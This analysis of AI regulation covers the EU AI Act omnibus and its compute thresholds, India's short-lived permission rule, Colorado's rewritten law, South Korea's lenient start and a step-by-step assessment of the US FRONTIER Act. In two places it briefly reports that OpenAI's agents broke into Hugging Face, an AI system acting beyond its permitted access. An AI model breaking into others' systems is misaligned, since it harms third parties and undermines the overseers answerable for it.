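The EU chose the opposite default for the European Commission's power to adjust parts of the AI Act. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. These terms appear in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the act in July 2026. The Commission must report on the power nine months before each period ends, so it still has to review the power each time.

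A scheduled review guards against neglect without the risk that the rule will expire. Its main weakness is that legislators can ignore the findings. A review can also lead to a stricter law. The AI Act requires officials to keep its list of banned practices under review, and the omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

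Phased start dates allow more time to explain how to meet a law's duties before they apply. Officials can also learn from the early parts of the law before the rest takes effect. The AI Act's original bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, with most of the rules for high-risk systems to follow in 2026 and 2027. But the heaviest duties tend to come last, which gives their opponents the most time to push for a delay.

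A penalty-free first year protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it is easier to defend for paperwork than for duties meant to prevent a serious accident. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face came out days before then. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

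*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models before release. It may not dare to use its powers. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

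In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator, often with some rules relaxed. This helps prevent a rule from blocking a product before anyone knows how risky the product is. Sandboxes suit hiring software well, because a trial with 200 applicants can do limited damage and a person can check every decision. A model that might help someone make a pathogen is suitable for a sandbox only if it stays inside the laboratory.

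The omnibus lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox for the whole bloc, with priority for smaller companies. It also postponed the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The first high-risk rules now start four months after that deadline, which leaves companies little time to learn from a trial.

### Ways to move a threshold

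Legislators have to decide what a compute threshold is for before choosing who may move it, because its purpose determines which way it should move. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow 3.3-fold and better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given ability. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should have risen to about 3.6 × 10^27 if it was meant to pick out the largest models, but fallen to about 1.3 × 10^25 if it was meant to catch a particular dangerous ability.

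In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) prefer the first purpose. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it regularly. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, which is a fair argument for regular reviews.

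| Who moves the threshold | Error this permits | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature, by passing a new law | An outdated threshold stays, whether it is too high or too low | A yearly report with a recommended figure |
| An agency, upwards only | Small models that have become dangerous stay exempt | A separate capability test |
| An agency, in either direction | Companies cannot plan, and officials can move it the wrong way | Published reasons and a notice period |
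| An agency, one model at a time | Officials overlook a model or single out a company unfairly | Published criteria and an appeal |

California relies on new legislation to cover developers that SB 53's thresholds miss, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. Letting an agency raise a threshold but not lower it would reassure startups, because no official could use that power to bring them under the law. This works for a rule about the largest models, but raising the threshold is the wrong direction for a rule about dangerous abilities, and companies that lobby the agency can only gain from any change.

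The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Developers would get some warning, though perhaps not enough for a model already in training. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold. This corrects an omission faster than changing the threshold would, but only if officials know about the model.

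The EU has not changed its 10^25 threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The omnibus did not change the threshold either.

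Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would not solve the problem for long. The median forecast mentioned earlier is that 81 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028, several times the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind. The February note also gave lower priority to the wider criteria for systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to keep a way of replacing the measure as well as the threshold, and the Commission seems to have put that off.

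### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory, quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*, also required platforms to label such models as fallible. The ministry acted shortly before national elections and after Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

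The word "unreliable" could describe every chatbot on the market. Startup founders objected, and the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity called the advisory a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW reports. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry concerns prompted the change.

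The new version kept the labels. It also widened the range of unlawful content that platforms had to keep out, according to Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI Usage by Platforms and Intermediaries*, so the ministry retreated only in part. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the episode as a sign of agility. The ministry corrected its mistake quickly, but it could do so because it had made the rule without needing a vote. Fourteen days was also too short a time to show what a permission requirement would have prevented or what burdens it would have imposed.

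### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care, as Alston & Bird explain. It created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in such decisions. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, businesses using these systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact.

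None of this took effect. Legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Senators introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

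The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments. The state's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists what replaced them:

- Developers must give businesses documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits.
- Businesses must tell people when they are dealing with such a system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the part it played.
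- People can correct wrong data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. Legislators set an expiry date for this grace period rather than for companies' duties, so the law becomes stricter if nobody acts.

The rewrite is not lighter for everyone, since it has no carve-out for small businesses that use these systems, as Alston & Bird point out. It may also create a new timing problem, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, to write the detailed rules on what people must be told after an unfavourable decision. xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

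Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan committee whose recommendations became the new law. It lists the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and a European deal of May 2026 among the signs of those worries. The European deal can hardly have had much influence, because the Colorado bill dates from May 1.

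### The EU's postponed duties

The EU also did not finish its detailed rules in time. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but the technical standards for meeting them were late and several countries were slow to name enforcers. The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The EU concedes in its regulation that the delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

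The omnibus mainly postponed deadlines. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028 instead of August 2027. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

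Companies lost money by preparing on time. According to the German estimate given earlier, keeping a high-risk system compliant costs about $100,000 a year. A company that was ready in August 2026 would spend about $133,000 on upkeep over the next 16 months, while a rival that had counted on a delay would spend nothing. That difference may lead more companies to count on a delay next time.

The delay will also permanently exempt some systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when the duties take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to bring stand-alone products to market and qualify for this exemption. Many will probably lose it when they update their software, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

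In other places the omnibus changed the duties. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it. The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules, but legislators kept it in a simplified form. They also strengthened enforcement for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office may now inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

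### South Korea's soft start

South Korea planned to enforce its AI law leniently. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, which gave companies just over a year before it took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry then promised not to fine anyone for at least another year. Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small sum for a large developer.

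This arrangement avoided Europe's last-minute change of dates. It also means that the first year provides little evidence of whether the law works, because the absence of fines in 2026 was planned and doesn't show compliance. The ministry could have learned more by publishing the violations it found during the year, without names or penalties. The "at least" in its promise also leaves room for another extension, which officials can grant without a vote in the legislature.

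### Premature rules or industry pressure?

People who would rather delay regulation can read this record as proof that governments acted too soon. India demanded permission for a class of models it had not clearly defined, and Europe set dates for duties that depended on standards that had not yet been written. Supporters of regulation can answer that a rule cannot have failed if it never took effect. On their reading, companies and their political allies have learned to attack a law before it can produce results that might justify it.

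The European case fits the first reading better, though it shows a lack of preparation more than a mistaken aim. The rules for general-purpose models and the fines for breaking them both started on schedule, even though they apply to some of the richest companies in the world. If lobbying power had determined which rules were delayed, these should have been delayed first. The general-purpose rules had a single enforcer and a finished Code of Practice, while the high-risk rules lacked standards and, in some countries, an enforcer. Leading model developers were also already doing much of what the act requires, which may explain part of the difference.

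Colorado's case is harder to judge. The vote of 57 to 6 suggests that the old law had few defenders left. But a court had already blocked that law, so some legislators may have voted for the replacement as the best they could still get. India's first advisory was so vague that it probably deserved to be dropped, regardless of who complained about it.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether a government relaxed only the rules that its stated reason covered. Missing technical standards justify delaying the duties that rely on them, but they do not explain why the EU softened the duty to train staff, which did not depend on any standards. Legislators justified that change by citing businesses' complaints and data on the burden for smaller firms, so whether it was a sensible correction or a concession depends on how good the data were.

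What happens at the next deadline, in December 2027, will be better evidence of why the EU delayed the duties. If the European standards are ready by then and the duties begin, the delay will have served the purpose legislators gave for it. Industry pressure becomes the likelier explanation if the EU postpones the duties again even though the standards are ready. Invoices from companies that complied early would also show whether the forecasts of high costs were right.

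Colorado could soon provide evidence about benefits as well. If people asked for 1,000 human reviews in 2027 and the reviewers overturned 200 decisions, the systems would be making many mistakes, and the preventive duties the state abandoned would look more reasonable. If careful reviewers overturned only five, the lighter law would look sufficient. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, so the attorney general could ask for these figures before the 60-day leniency ends in 2030.

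## Testing one bill step by step: the FRONTIER Act

Colorado and the EU rewrote their AI laws after passing them, whereas Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan spent seven weeks revising their bill before introducing it. They published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that most of the draft became eleven smaller bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. The rules for the most powerful models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July.

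### Three tiers and four developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It becomes "very large" if they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Because these totals cover three years, the $50 million threshold averages only about $17 million a year.

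Four invented developers show how the tiers work.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | $30 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | $80 million | $1.5 billion | Large |
| C | Above 10^26 | $6 billion | $12 billion | Very large |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | Any amount | Not covered |

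**Developer A** must publish a transparency report with each new model, describing the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so the bill covers more thefts than the laws in New York and Illinois.

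**Developer B** has the same duties and several more. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. About every three months it must send the department a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must also register and pay a fee.

**Developer C** must do all of this and retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The IVO reports at least every six months. C then has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

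**Developer D** has no duties at all, not even to notify the government that it exists.

The results for A and D look wrong. A has the same model as B and spends as much on research, but it doesn't need a plan to protect the model's weights from theft. Its transparency report may also contain little, because the bill calls for risk assessments conducted under the developer's framework, and A isn't required to have a framework. A laboratory that raised $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in this tier. Dropping the $50 million revenue condition would solve the problem, since the $1 billion spending condition already exempts startups.

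D is a rich company whose model falls just short of the compute threshold. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, and D trained its model a year after A, D's model would be about as capable as one that took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with A's methods. With 25% more compute, D would cross the threshold and, if it had spent $10 billion, go straight into the top tier. If companies had to register at 10^25 FLOP, the government would at least know about those like D.

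C's result is more sensible but involves some duplication. Its yearly auditor checks whether C followed its framework, and its IVO has to report on the same question, though one body could do both jobs.

### Timing

The bill would act early, mostly by imposing duties that companies can already meet. C owes California much of the same paperwork today, so the bill would add little cost even if Congress had acted too soon. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on the June draft, also argues for starting now, because serious intervention may become necessary within a few years, only the federal government could carry it out, and the government cannot build the expertise in days or months.

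The bill does little to build that expertise. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many other tasks, from reviewing every incident report to granting licences. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, but the July bill provides no money beyond fees to cover the cost of registration.

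The IVO duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If the office took its full 180 days to write the rules and licensed such an IVO the same day, C would need one about 18 months after the bill became law. The duty could start much later, because the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence, and an administration that disliked the idea could delay it by licensing nobody.

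### Strength

No developer would need the government's approval to release a model. Large developers would need a current registration to operate, but the registration covers ownership and contact details, as it does in New York and Illinois.

The bill is still stronger than the state laws, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework written in general terms. A federal minimum could require xAI to include more in its framework.

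The standard for IVOs is weaker than it sounds. They must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1% would prevent $9 billion in expected damage, but read literally, the definition would not require it. The definition should also require any safeguard that costs much less than the expected damage it prevents.

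It is also unclear what happens if C rejects its IVO's advice. The bill sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not answering its report, but not for rejecting its advice. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might close the gap, but the bill's wording may refer only to corrections by the IVO.

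The July bill also lacks the June draft's section on whistleblowers. Bullock had thought that section too weak, because it protected only people who reported violations of federal law and not those who reported a serious but legal danger. State whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, since the bill's clause on state laws doesn't mention them.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strictest power applies to all three tiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

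1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
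4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must hear the case quickly.

A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is far better than the procedure Anthropic faced in June. Under the bill, the company would have learned the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. But no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before a judge reviewed them. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception may not help a company that says an official used a valid law to punish it for its politics. Allowing a court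 to hear urgent challenges within the first 45 days would be a modest and useful change.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a covered developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose again, and they could not turn the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 into a ban. They could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as a security threat too small to count as catastrophic. The clause would not protect D, which is not a frontier developer.

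### Scope and cost

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, saying that the spending conditions let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. The figures mostly support him. If a framework, an audit and the other second-tier duties cost $5 million a year, B would spend 19% of its revenue on them, but that is only 1% of the $500 million a year it spends on AI, so it could afford them. California's law and the June draft both set a threshold of $500 million in revenue, which would have exempted B from their main duties.

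Moving up a tier would strain a company's staff more than its budget. If the law had been in force for a year and A earned just over $20 million more, A would have 90 days to write a framework and hire an auditor. The fines could also be severe, because each day of a violation counts separately. If B published its framework 30 days late, it could owe $30 million, more than it earns in a year. For C, the same fine would be 1.5% of annual revenue. No developer would lose sales while waiting for approval.

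### Open weights

The bill has no exemption for open-weight models, but most of its duties suit them. Publishing the weights of a model that was previously available only online can count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report, so a model released in stages would be reviewed again before its weights were published, which cannot be undone. The developer must report an incident only once it knows enough to believe that one has happened, and it does not have to monitor copies run by other people.

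Two phrases in the bill need revision. "Loss of control" of a model is a reportable incident, but the bill doesn't define it, and every open-weight developer in one sense gives up control of its model when it releases the weights. The bill also counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold. A startup that lightly fine-tuned someone else's open model could therefore worry that it had become a frontier developer. SB 1047 dealt with this by setting a minimum amount of fine-tuning, and the FRONTIER Act could do the same.

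An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

The bill does not make clear whether the baseline for marginal risk includes other public AI models. It covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which suggests that a model adds no risk if another public model offers the same help. But it excludes information only if people can find it in a source other than an AI model. Lawyers could therefore argue either side of Anthropic's claim in June that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable.

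### Capture

C would choose and pay its own IVO. The bill guards against leniency mainly by threatening the IVO with the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

In the earlier auditing example, a lenient report paid off unless the penalty for it exceeded $40 million. An IVO with five clients, each worth $2 million a year, would lose exactly $40 million if it went four years without a licence. Perhaps only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so few IVOs would have more than five clients. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because after a catastrophe victims could sue a licensed IVO only for deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need unusually strong proof.

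IVOs must also disclose their funding and show they are independent of the AI industry, although most of their income may come from it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and the barriers to entry. This is a good safeguard because the office does not answer to the Commerce Department. But it can only make recommendations, and its first report is due within a year of the law's passage, when C may not yet have hired anyone.

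The bill's supporters include groups that specialise in verification. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the head of Fathom, who wants a competitive market of independent verifiers. A law that required verification would increase demand for their expertise.

### Revision

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. This conflicts with the bill's instructions to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk and to take account of better algorithms. If better algorithms made models like D's dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. A power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, would let the Under Secretary cover such models without lowering the threshold for every startup.

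The thresholds are due for review at least every two years, and any increase must wait another 180 days. If the largest training runs keep growing 3.3-fold a year, they will grow about elevenfold in two years. The rules on frameworks are due for review every year, which better suits the pace of the technology. Neither the developers' duties nor the limits on state laws have an expiry date.

### The fight over state laws

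Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the most disputed part of the bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have put nothing in their place. Trump's executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports.

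The June 2026 draft offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. One early news account mistakenly applied the three-year limit to the developers' duties. Trahan's office told Saxena that the freeze would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

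Two software trade groups backed the draft, but three leading House Democrats on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against other state measures. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption did more harm than the rest did good. No earlier federal preemption law had used the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so it was unclear how broadly courts would interpret it.

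The July bill has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as the target. The change won over many critics, including Bullock, who now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

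Supporters of a single standard have a reasonable case here. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, wants clear, uniform rules instead of rules that differ by state. For C, the federal duties would be at least as demanding as the state ones in most respects, and one regulator could enforce them with more expertise than three.

But the clause has two serious defects. First, it would take effect at once, while federal frameworks and audits would not be due for a year. AVERI asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready. Second, the clause would protect every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. Congress would require nothing of D or of a 40-person company with a dangerous biology model, and would forbid the states to require a safety framework or an audit from them. Congress could fix both defects simply by overriding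 state duties only for developers with equivalent federal duties, and only once those duties have begun.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that goes further. It would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

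A federal minimum leaves states free to pass stricter laws, but it helps companies much less than a ceiling would. A developer that met the federal rules would usually satisfy the weaker state laws too, so overriding those would save it little beyond paperwork. The stricter laws, which are the expensive ones, would remain. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear how she would settle such cases.

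Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA wants a harmonised national approach, and told a Washington panel on 1 December that conflicting rules could lead some services to leave certain states. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House helped stop, accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposes broad preemption because states may need to respond quickly to new dangers. Keith reports that Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. That would probably reduce the patchwork of state rules more than a low federal minimum would, because states would have less reason to add their own.

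### Where the bill stands

The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

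The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Trahan could introduce her version in the new, Democratic-controlled House, but she would be doing so without Obernolte, the Republican partner who made the original bipartisan. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.
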